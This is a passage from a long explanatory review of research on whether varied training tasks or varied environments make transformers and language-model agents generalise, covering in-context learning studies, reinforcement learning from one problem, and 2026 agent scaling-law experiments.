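Most language-model agents never face this problem after release, because their weights no longer change. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the fixed weights to the cost and complexity of repeated updates. According to Dohare and colleagues, developers with a lot of new data usually train a new network on the old and new data together. The new network therefore learns from a mixture of all the data instead of a sequence of changes.

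A frozen agent can still adapt by using its memory, as AdA did in XLand. A small transfer gap clearly helps such an agent, because it has to cope with new conditions as soon as it meets them. The Banyan results therefore support very varied training for agents that will be frozen afterwards.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two ways of adapting. They gave a language model 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. The model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts when it started each task afresh, and on 49.4% when its input included records of earlier attempts. Also updating its weights raised the success rate to 51.6%. With the records, the model spent less time looking things up but often failed to check details of the current task. Adding reinforcement learning partly corrected this failure.

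In this comparison, the tasks changed but each environment stayed the same, so what the agent learned about the repository or database remained true. If the database were reorganised every week, old records would be less useful and could even mislead the agent, which might then need to keep updating its weights. In Banyan, the agents that kept improving were those with moderately varied tasks, not those with the most varied.

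## One training objective on varied text

The language models behind most current AI agents begin with one narrow objective. During pretraining, a model reads text and predicts each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training reduces the average of

loss = −log *p*(next token | earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The formula does not mention translation, arithmetic or programming, but models trained this way learn to do all three, and the most general AI systems so far have started from them. Developers add further training afterwards, but most of a model's breadth is already there. On its face, this is the best evidence that a narrow objective can produce general capability if the surroundings vary enough.

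### The tasks hidden in text

Prediction rewards other skills because people used those skills to write the text. If a document contains the words "The French word for bread is", a model that knows no French might give "pain" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6, while a model that knows the word might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. Learning French therefore reduces the same loss as learning to add, or to follow a detective story well enough to guess the murderer's name.

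Large models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could often continue a short list of questions and answers correctly, even if it had not been trained specifically on that kind of question.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) treats pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. A randomly chosen task θ determines the probability of each token given the earlier ones. The model receives the tokens but not θ, so θ is much like the hidden context of a reinforcement-learning agent. Unlike an agent's actions, however, the model's predictions during pretraining don't affect the text that follows.

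A supporter of the environment claim can say that the objective is always to predict the next token and only the documents vary. A supporter of the objective claim can reply that translating, adding and naming the murderer are different goals that share a format. The loss formula fits both descriptions, as the rewards did in the rooms with a sign. Under either description, the best continuation of the same few words depends on the document, so a model has to infer the kind of document to predict well.

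Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of web pages, let alone vary their number while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have therefore studied the question by training small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on artificial data in which they can count the tasks.

### From memorising tasks to solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks that each consist of a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The transformer sees up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, with each output given by

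*y* = **w** · **x** + noise

and has to predict the output for each new input. The researchers drew *M* lists at random before training began, and every training sequence used one of them. They then tested the transformer on lists it had never met.

A model can make these predictions well in two ways. A memoriser averages the *M* training lists, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples. A general learner ignores the training lists and estimates **w** from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method that slightly favours small values.

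A version with a single hidden number, *w*, shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks were *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, and a new task has *w* = 2. In the examples, an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, so the correct answer for an input of 3 is 6. The memoriser uses *w* = 1, the nearer of its two training tasks, and predicts 3. Ridge regression, with the noise level used in the study, estimates *w* as 1.9 and predicts 5.7.

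With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memoriser, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues varied the amount of training and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks pushed the transformer towards memorising and made it worse at new tasks, while above it, more training made the transformer better at new tasks, even though the set of training tasks was still limited.

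This is surprising because memorising would have given a lower training loss both above and below the threshold. The transformers generalised by not fully minimising their objective. The objective was the same throughout, so variety in the data determined which solution training found.

Lengthening the lists from 8 numbers to 32 raised the threshold only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000, although the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with list length. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less room to memorise. A penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. A penalty on connections similarly helped Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks.

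*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar change in image recognition. The researchers made new tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. In one task, for instance, all the sevens might be labelled 2. The transformer saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

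With few training tasks, the network memorised them all and labelled images correctly without needing examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from. It began to learn unfamiliar tasks from examples only when there were at least 8,192 training tasks and the network was large enough.

The transformer had then learned a way of learning that also worked on other collections of images. After training on digits and seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network trained in the ordinary way on the same 99 pictures. On colour photographs of objects and animals it was correct only 19% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Ordinary training reached only 15% on these photographs because 99 examples are too few. This is real transfer, but only to other problems of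 sorting small images into ten classes.

### Which properties of the data matter

The transformer in those two studies received tasks designed to be learned from examples. Ordinary text isn't arranged that way. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of natural data could still produce in-context learning.

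The experiments used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A transformer saw eight characters with their labels, then had to label a ninth. In the basic experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could either memorise the labels or find the same character among the eight and copy its label. The test used new characters with random labels, which only the second method could handle.

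Several properties of the training data encouraged the transformer to look at the examples:

- Burstiness. In-context learning improved when the character to be labelled tended to appear several times in the same sequence. Words in text cluster in a similar way, as a surname does in a news story.
- Many rare classes. It improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer and harder to memorise.
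- Changing meanings. It improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, like the word "bank" in articles about rivers and finance.
- Variation within a class. It improved when different people had drawn the same character.

In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of classes. Networks usually got worse at memorising as they got better at in-context learning, but language models can do both. Chan and colleagues produced both abilities in one network by making a few characters very common and most rare. The frequency of the *r*-th most common character was proportional to 1/*r*^α, and both abilities were strong when α was 1, which is roughly its value for words in natural languages. In-context learning declined when the data was more skewed.

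Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to use the examples, so varied data was not enough by itself. The results with AdA in XLand were similar.

Chan and colleagues' results help explain why web text is such good training material. It contains many rare names, facts and formats that a model can't fully memorise, and nearby text often helps to predict them. An equally large collection in which every item was common and always meant the same thing would do less to train a model to learn from context. The variety that matters makes earlier answers unreliable but leaves clues to the new ones, much as learning benefits an animal when conditions change between generations but hold steady within a lifetime.

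### General learning that fades

The ability to learn new tasks can also disappear during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated from one of *K* tables, which gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. A transformer could memorise the tables or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

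Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in the number of tables, *K*. Below the lower threshold, transformers memorised the tables and never learned to handle new ones well. Between the thresholds, they learned the general method but eventually abandoned it and memorised the tables. Above the higher threshold, *K*₂, they apparently kept the general method for good, because they could not reliably store and retrieve so many tables. The general method lasted longer as *K* approached *K*₂, and its duration was roughly proportional to 1/(*K*₂ − *K*)². Raising *K* from half of *K*₂ to three-quarters of it should therefore make the method last about four times as long.

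*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the fading of generalisation as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, because every task has to be stored. Early in training there is too little evidence to justify that complexity, so the transformer uses the simpler, general method. As evidence accumulates, it shifts towards memorising. The paper's mathematical model, which has three adjustable numbers, predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three different settings. In that model, doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time before generalisation fades.

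A test at one point in training may therefore mislead us about whether a set of tasks produces general learning. An agent that generalises after a week of practice on 1,000 tasks might no longer generalise after a year.

### Tasks unlike those in training

In Raventós and colleagues' study, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They treated each hidden list of ten numbers as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. They then tested the transformers on directions outside that region, including some almost opposite its centre.

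When the training region extended less than about 120° from its centre, the transformers did well inside it but got worse outside it. When it extended further, they did equally well in every direction. The number of tasks and their spread both mattered, so thousands of similar tasks could not replace different ones. The best solution to the training problem would never give an answer outside the region, so here too the transformers generalised by departing from that solution.

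The result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions a region that extends 120° from its centre contains about 94% of all directions. The transformers had to extend their method to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions the region contains 75%, and the threshold was still about 120°. Training on a small part of the possible tasks was not enough in either case.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a related limit for a simplified transformer. The network can solve new combinations of its training tasks, but its error grows as tasks move outside the set of possible combinations. If the training lists vary only in their first five numbers, for example, the network will not learn to handle a task that depends on the sixth. Ordinary transformers can fail even on combinations of their training tasks.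 Goddard and colleagues' transformers did so when trained on lists from a narrow region, although any list of ten numbers is a combination of those training lists.

Kwon and colleagues also found that variety can speed up training. A transformer trained on three types of function together learned faster than transformers trained on each type alone. Their explanation is that the transformer trained on all three has to learn only once what the tasks have in common, much as Kashtan's circuits reused their XOR modules.

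Whether in-context learning still works after a change also depends on the type of change. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reports that error barely increased under one shift in the mixture of tasks. But Goddard and colleagues describe other studies in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution or when a new kind of function connected inputs to outputs. Azizian and Hasan find that including more extreme tasks in pretraining helps a model recognise unusual tasks, but makes it generalise worse if training data are scarce.

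These experiments support the idea that one objective can produce a general method when the data are varied enough. But each method was general only within a narrow domain, such as solving any linear problem or labeling any small image, and the networks needed training data that varied in what we would ordinarily call the task.

### Learning to predict worlds without language

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing varied worlds without varied human goals. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours' states, as in Conway's Game of Life. Lee and colleagues used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states per cell. Each sequence followed its own rule, set by a small random neural network. A transformer had to predict how the grid would develop, which encouraged it to infer the rule from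 the earlier steps.

The researchers then trained the same transformer on text. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, ended with about 6% lower perplexity than one trained on text alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The model also reached the text-only model's final perplexity with 1.6 times less training. Training first on 164 million tokens of automata worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text. Sequences of nested brackets, which all follow one grammar, helped less, although they also differ from automata in other ways.

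This is good evidence that predicting many different worlds can teach a network something useful for language, but the gains in reasoning were uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, a smaller model's score on a set of school math problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With four attempts, its score on a varied set of language tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The automata also made up less than 0.2% of the largest model's data, and nearly all its information about the human world still had to come from text.

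### Adding explicit tasks: FLAN and Gato

Several groups tried to make models general by training them on a growing list of named tasks, before it was clear how capable models could become through prediction alone. Google's FLAN, introduced in 2021, was a 137-billion-parameter language model further trained on about 60 collections of language problems rewritten as instructions, a method called instruction tuning. The researchers grouped the collections into 12 types, such as translation and reading comprehension, and tested FLAN on types they had held out. Without seeing examples, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets. Training on more types generally improved its performance on the held-out ones. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though, instruction tuning worsened performance on held-out types.

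In 2022 Google researchers extended instruction tuning to 1,836 tasks. Performance improved, but most of the gain came from the first 282. The researchers suggested that the later tasks may have added little variety, or that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it already contains. Instruction tuning has since become a routine stage of training, and researchers now debate whether reinforcement learning also mainly draws out what a model has already learned.

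DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, used one network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded behaviour, and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. It was therefore mostly competent at tasks it had practised. When the researchers trained it further on four held-out tasks, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with an Atari boxing game. Gato matched or beat average human scores in 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so in 44. Training on all the tasks together did not make Gato better at each one, though the shared network may have had too little capacity for so many.

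Later robot models such as π0.5 have had more success with transfer. But π0.5 started from a network already trained on images and text, so its breadth did not come only from its robot tasks.

### One problem, one game

Since 2025, researchers have tried the opposite approach of giving a pretrained language model very narrow further training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the steps in successful answers more likely.

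In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, about the same as after training on 1,200 problems.

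One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must have known most of it already. Rewarding it only for formatting its answers correctly produced about three quarters of the gain, raising its MATH500 score to 65.0%. *Spurious Rewards*, another 2025 paper, reported that random rewards raised a larger Qwen mathematics model's score by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the effect depended on what each model had learned in pretraining.

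SPIRAL, also from 2025, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play simple games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one card from a pack of three and make a small bet. Playing only this game raised the model's scores by about 8.6 percentage points in mathematics and 8.4 in general reasoning. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games raised the scores less. The researchers found that the model had carried over habits from the game, such as considering cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

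The hide-and-seek agents' skills transferred much less than the SPIRAL model's. Those agents started from scratch, whereas the SPIRAL model had trained on a great deal of mathematics before it played poker. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference in transfer.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Forge* how much a model gains from training on several tasks rather than one narrow task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to ten optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities or packing valuable items into a limited space. They tested it on five benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions.

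| Further training | Average on the five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on route-finding alone | 51.5 to 52.9 |
| On three optimisation tasks | 53.0 |
| On five tasks | 52.9 |
| On seven tasks | 53.1 |
| On all ten tasks | 53.6 |
| On mathematics problems alone | 53.9 |
| Imitation of good solutions to all ten tasks | 38.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks matters more for generalisation than the amount of data, but their figures support this only weakly. The best version trained on route-finding alone achieved more than three quarters of the improvement gained from training on all ten tasks. Changing the order and difficulty of the route-finding problems moved the average by 1.4 points, while going from three tasks to ten moved it by 0.6.

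Much of the gain was also in following instructions, where the score rose from 73.5 to 79.6 with all ten tasks. The rewards included a bonus for answering in the required format, which may have made the model better at following instructions in general. The rise in scientific knowledge, from 33.3 to 37.4, is eight more correct answers on a test of 198 questions. Narrow reinforcement learning helped modestly outside its own domain.

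The training method mattered much more than the number of tasks. Imitating good solutions to the same ten tasks lowered the average by 12 points. Hu and colleagues found the same contrast in robots. Their explanation, that reinforcement learning disrupts less of what a model has already learned, also fits this result.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, then gains from one problem or one game are evidence about pretraining, and say little about narrow objectives. Researchers have tested this by giving the original model more attempts. The usual measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then

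pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models without reinforcement learning catch up with their RL-trained counterparts when both get many attempts at each problem.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could already solve them in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved each one at least once within 64 attempts.

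Very small interventions can also draw out reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring the model's performance close to that of its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. A study described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning materially changed the model's choices at fewer than 3% of token positions. At those positions, the newly favoured token had always been among the base model's top five choices.

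By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem on about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will succeed on about 60% of attempts. No single step is new, but the model can now solve problems that it almost never solved before. For a problem with 50 such steps, the base model would need about a hundred billion attempts to expect one success, so saying that it already had the ability is not very informative.

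Evidence from inside the networks is harder to interpret. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features that reinforcement learning seems to have built from scratch. One responds to phrases that split a problem into parts, and another to a standard phrase for announcing the final answer. The first might reflect a new reasoning skill, but the second looks more like a habit in how the model presents answers.

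Training length also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a model seemed to have stopped improving, but another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a lenient score. The paper concludes that short training mostly draws out latent ability, while longer training can add modest real improvements. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems at the edge of what the base model can do.

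Both sides accept that the starting point matters, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model produces a correct answer. A pretrained model that plays poker can already compare cases and multiply probabilities, and sometimes does so unprompted. An untrained network would have to discover those methods by trial and error, and training on a three-card game is unlikely to produce any that are useful outside poker.

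## Language-model agents: more environments or more tasks

Pretrained language models can learn much more from practice than untrained networks can, so developers have to decide what they should practise. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act, for example by running code or using an app, and then shows it the result. Developers can train an agent in more environments, such as new apps and websites, or on more tasks in the same environments. Other language models can now generate both environments and tasks cheaply, and in 2026 several groups measured how much each helps.

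### Adding environments, tasks and attempts separately

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, has the most detailed comparison. Its main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 language models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems using Python. Each problem is a task, and an environment is a particular set of tools for solving it. In one environment, Python keeps variables from one step to the next, and in another it clears them. Other environments block a common library or cut off output after 200 characters.

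The researchers converted each success rate into a loss:

loss = −log(success rate)

A success rate of 25% is a loss of 1.39, and 50% is a loss of 0.69. They then modelled the loss as a sum:

loss = *L*∞ + *A*·*T*^(−α_T) + *B*·*E*^(−α_E) + *C*·*R*^(−α_R) + interaction

*T* is the number of tasks, *E* the number of environments, and *R* the number of attempts at each task in each environment. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. Each α is a scaling exponent, and the larger it is, the faster its term shrinks.

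To measure α_E, the researchers varied the number of environments from 8 to 256 and kept the same 10,240 tasks. To measure α_T, they varied the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240 and kept the number of environments at 256. Every run used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight attempts at each pairing, and 1,000 updates to the model. Agents with more environments therefore had the same amount of practice overall, but less in each environment. An agent with 256 environments had about 1,000 pairings in each, compared with 32,000 for an agent with eight.

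For the 8-billion-parameter model, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work tested. In a control that kept the tools the same and changed only superficial content, the exponent was 0.07, so just making environments look different achieved very little.

These exponents are hard to reconcile with some of the study's success rates. In preliminary runs to choose the settings, an eightfold increase in environments, from 64 to 512, raised success from 28.1% to 31.5%. A similar increase in tasks, from about 2,600 to 20,500, raised it from 27.9% to 31.2%. If all the loss above *L*∞ had shrunk with an exponent of 0.41, the extra environments would have raised success to about 55%. Much of the loss may depend on something else, such as model size, but the study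 puts *L*∞ at only 0.10 and does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, and these runs don't clearly support that order.

The researchers tested the formula on a larger budget and a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, using it to divide the budget among environments, tasks and attempts. The formula predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. When almost all of the same budget went to repeated attempts, the model reached 42.9%. This is good evidence against relying on repetition, which the researchers describe as the dominant practice, but weaker evidence on whether environments are better than tasks.

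Tasks and environments also depend on each other. When there were few environments, adding tasks gave almost no benefit. The researchers captured this with the interaction term:

interaction = −0.18 · (*E*·*T*)^(−0.21)

This term is negative, so it reduces the loss, but it moves towards zero as the number of tasks grows. That cancels part of the benefit of adding tasks, and it cancels the most when *E* is small. An agent that has used only one version of Python may already have learned most of what further problems could teach it about using tools.

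### New worlds and new tools

The mathematics experiments vary only the tools, because all the agents work in Python. For other kinds of work, the researchers also varied the code repository, app or website in which the agent works, which they call the world. Each world has its own contents and rules. They kept the amount of training and the number of environments (64) the same, and changed how many worlds the environments came from. For example, an agent might use 64 sets of tools in one repository, or eight sets in each of eight repositories.

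| Worlds | Tool structures per world | Success in coding | Success with apps | Success on websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | Not tested |

Training in more environments helped every time. For coding, the test repositories were all new to the agents, so the improvement shows generalisation to new environments. The website result is weaker evidence. Its test tasks came from the same five sites as the training tasks, so an agent trained on four sites was already familiar with more of the test than one trained on fewer.

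The researchers estimated an exponent of 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for tool structures, and between 0.24 and 0.27 for tasks. The figures for tool structures and tasks are too close to distinguish, so the advantage of environments over tasks came mainly from new worlds. In mathematics, which had only one world, new tool structures had the higher exponent of 0.41, perhaps because they were the only source of variety in the agent's environment.

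An exponent shows what happens to one term of the sum. With ten times as many worlds, or ten times as many tasks, the corresponding term shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

- worlds: 10^(−0.44) ≈ 0.36
- tasks: 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56

The effect on the agent also depends on the initial size of each term. Suppose worlds account for 0.2 of the loss and tasks for 0.6. Ten times as many worlds would remove about 0.13, while ten times as many tasks would remove about 0.26, so adding tasks would reduce the loss more despite their lower exponent.

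The evidence covers only about a tenfold increase in worlds, so a prediction for a thousand worlds would go far beyond it. The experiments in the table used at most eight worlds, and a separate one with 11 repositories gave a similar exponent of 0.46. In coding, the first doubling of worlds added 4.4 points, the second 2.8 and the third 0.9. Some of that decline is due to the experiment's design, because each doubling also halved the number of tool structures in each world.

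### What environments and tasks cost

The researchers used one environment generator and one task generator, and paid about $4.10 for each new environment and $0.18 for each new task. Since tool structures and tasks have similar exponents but an environment costs about 23 times as much as a task, they recommend buying tasks once an agent has covered the main kinds of tool.

That recommendation also depends on how many of each a developer already has, because gains in the formula depend on proportional increases. With 256 environments and 10,240 tasks, doubling the environments would cost about $1,050, compared with about $1,840 for doubling the tasks. However, the researchers' generators could make only 384 different tool structures, and after that somebody would have to design new kinds of variation.

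According to the study, new worlds are a better investment than either if each world costs less than about $40. The most useful kind of variety may also be the most expensive, because a repository with working tools and a reliable way to check the agent's work plausibly costs more than that.

Another advantage of generated environments is that developers can use many of them before agents' performance suffers. The researchers mixed real and generated data in different proportions and looked for the ratio at which success fell 5% below what agents achieved with real data alone. That ratio was about 9.4 generated examples to each real one for environments, 3.4 for tasks, and 1.4 for recorded attempts. Their explanation is that an environment made of code has to run, which exposes many of its faults. A model's own attempts have no such check, so training on them can reinforce the model's mistakes.

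### More apps or more requests

Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) asked a similar question about agents that use apps in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They had a language model write 64 apps for shopping, music, fitness and other everyday purposes, with 10,472 functions in total. The model also wrote requests, such as one to buy a red mug, along with a program to check whether the agent had fulfilled each one.

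The researchers could control four quantities:

- *A*, the number of apps
- *T*, the number of requests per app
- *S*, the number of different starting databases for each request
- *D*, the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the request

The number of training tasks is *A* × *T* × *S*. The study trained 849 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on different combinations of these three numbers. It compared the combinations by testing the models on four new generated apps and on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests in nine apps that the models had not trained on.

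Unlike the Python agents, these models learned by imitation, because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute to repeat for every combination. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models learned to reproduce its first successful attempt. Imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning in some of the robot and language-model studies, so the best mixture might differ for agents that learn from their own attempts.

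The best number of apps depended on the total number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more. Dividing 512 tasks among 64 apps gives each app only eight, compared with 64 each when there are 4,096 tasks. Szot and colleagues suspect that with a small total number of tasks, it is better to learn a few apps properly.

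This fits the results for the Python agents. The runs that measured the environment exponent always had 10,240 tasks, well above the number at which Apple's models did best with 64 apps. Both studies found that extra tasks are of limited use without enough environments, but Apple's also found that the same is true of extra environments when there are too few tasks.

The starting databases are a cleaner test of environment variation, because the request stays the same while the contents of the app change. A request for a red mug might come with a different catalogue and customer account each time. One database per request was best with fewer than 512 tasks, two were best between 512 and 4,096, and four were best beyond that. Once the agents had enough requests, they benefited more from repeating them with different databases than from receiving new requests. Adding irrelevant data also helped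 at large budgets, presumably because the agents had to learn to search for what they needed.

A new database can change which steps the agent has to take. For example, the agent may have to search a longer catalogue or rule out a similar product. A superficial change leaves the best actions the same, so the benefit of new databases need not conflict with the exponent of 0.07 for superficial changes in the Python experiments. Supporters of the objective claim could also cite the benefit of new databases if they count the starting state as part of the task.

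Szot and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for an agent's score on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = σ(*c*₀ + *c*_A log₂(*A*·*S*·*D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*_T log₂ *T*)^ν

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the number of apps, the number of databases and the amount of data. The second determines how close the agent gets to that ceiling as the number of requests per app grows, so in this formula adding requests cannot make up for having too few apps.

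The researchers fitted the formula to the three quarters of runs that used the least computing power, then used it to predict the rest. Its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only the total number of tasks. This is strong evidence that the mixture matters, but weaker evidence for a fixed ceiling, because the researchers added the ceiling to the formula after seeing the curves.

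They also compared two ways of using 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps, 1,024 requests per app and one database for each request. The other had 64 apps, 128 requests per app, four databases for each request and more irrelevant data. On the harder part of AppWorld, the success rates were:

| Model size | No further training | More requests per app | More apps and databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 14.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
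| 9 billion | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| 27 billion | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

The more varied mixture did better every time, but its advantage fell from 6.6 points for the smallest of these models to 0.3 for the largest. A large model may have learned enough about apps in pretraining that the choice of mixture matters less. On ASTRA-Bench, another test of app use, the 27-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.2% to 77.3% after training on the mixture with more requests, and to 79.3% after training on the one with more apps. When the researchers trained it four times over on all 458,752 tasks, it reached 82.3%.

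### When more environments make agents worse

Adding more environments can do harm if they are very different from one another. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 games and puzzles, including Othello, small sudokus and a walk across a frozen lake, and set aside 30 for testing. They used reinforcement learning to train models on different subsets of the rest, giving the models pictures of each game instead of written descriptions.

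In one experiment, each environment had 256 training examples, so adding environments did not reduce the amount of training in each one. Success in the test environments rose to 36.4% with 60 training environments, then fell to 23.6% with 160.

Part of the problem is negative transfer between environments. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six puzzles, then one model on all six. They did this once with pictures of the puzzles and once with written descriptions. With text, the separate models averaged 70.4% and the combined model 69.5%. With pictures, the averages were 48.4% and 43.2%. The drop on sudoku was especially large, from 72.9% to 59.1%.

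The researchers gave every model the same total amount of practice, so the combined model practiced each puzzle about a sixth as much as a specialist did. That handicap was the same for text and pictures, so it can't explain why the loss was much larger with pictures. They found that the visual puzzles pulled the network's weights in opposite directions more often than the text puzzles did, so learning one puzzle interfered with learning another.

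They then looked for a smaller set of environments that would work well together. A language model broke down recorded attempts at each game into abilities, such as finding the target's position or planning a path. Starting with an empty set, the selection method repeatedly added the environment with the highest gain:

gain = new abilities covered − overlap with the chosen set − conflict with the chosen set

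It measured conflict by how far two environments pulled the weights in opposite directions. It stopped after 30 environments, when the set covered all 72 main abilities. The table gives scores in the test environments for a model with 4 billion parameters. Puzzles require a single answer, while games require a series of moves.

| Training environments | Puzzles | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
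| 30 drawn evenly from the existing categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170, with 5.7 times as much practice | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on all 170 environments made the model worse at unfamiliar games than it was without training, unless it had much more practice. Training on the 30 chosen environments gave better results with less practice, and also worked better for a model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the benefit disappeared without the check for conflict. Oddly, though, training on 60 unselected environments had reached 36.4% in the earlier experiment, well above either score for the chosen 30. The study doesn't reconcile these results, so it is stronger evidence that the choice of environments matters than that 30 is the right number.

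Each game has its own goal as well as its own rules, so these results do not favour tasks over environments. The experiments show that adding environments and objectives together can do harm, which is a problem both for the claim that varied environments produce general capability and for the claim that varied objectives do.

The Forge study by Li and colleagues is closer to a test of objectives alone. Going from three kinds of optimisation problem to ten added only 0.6 points. Rewarding the model for how good its solutions were, and not just for finding valid ones, had a larger effect, raising its average on the general benchmarks from 51.1 to 53.6. Adding mathematics problems to the ten optimisation problems raised it only slightly further, to 54.2. Broader objectives helped, but the gains were small enough that a different training method could easily outweigh them.

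### Changing the software around the agent

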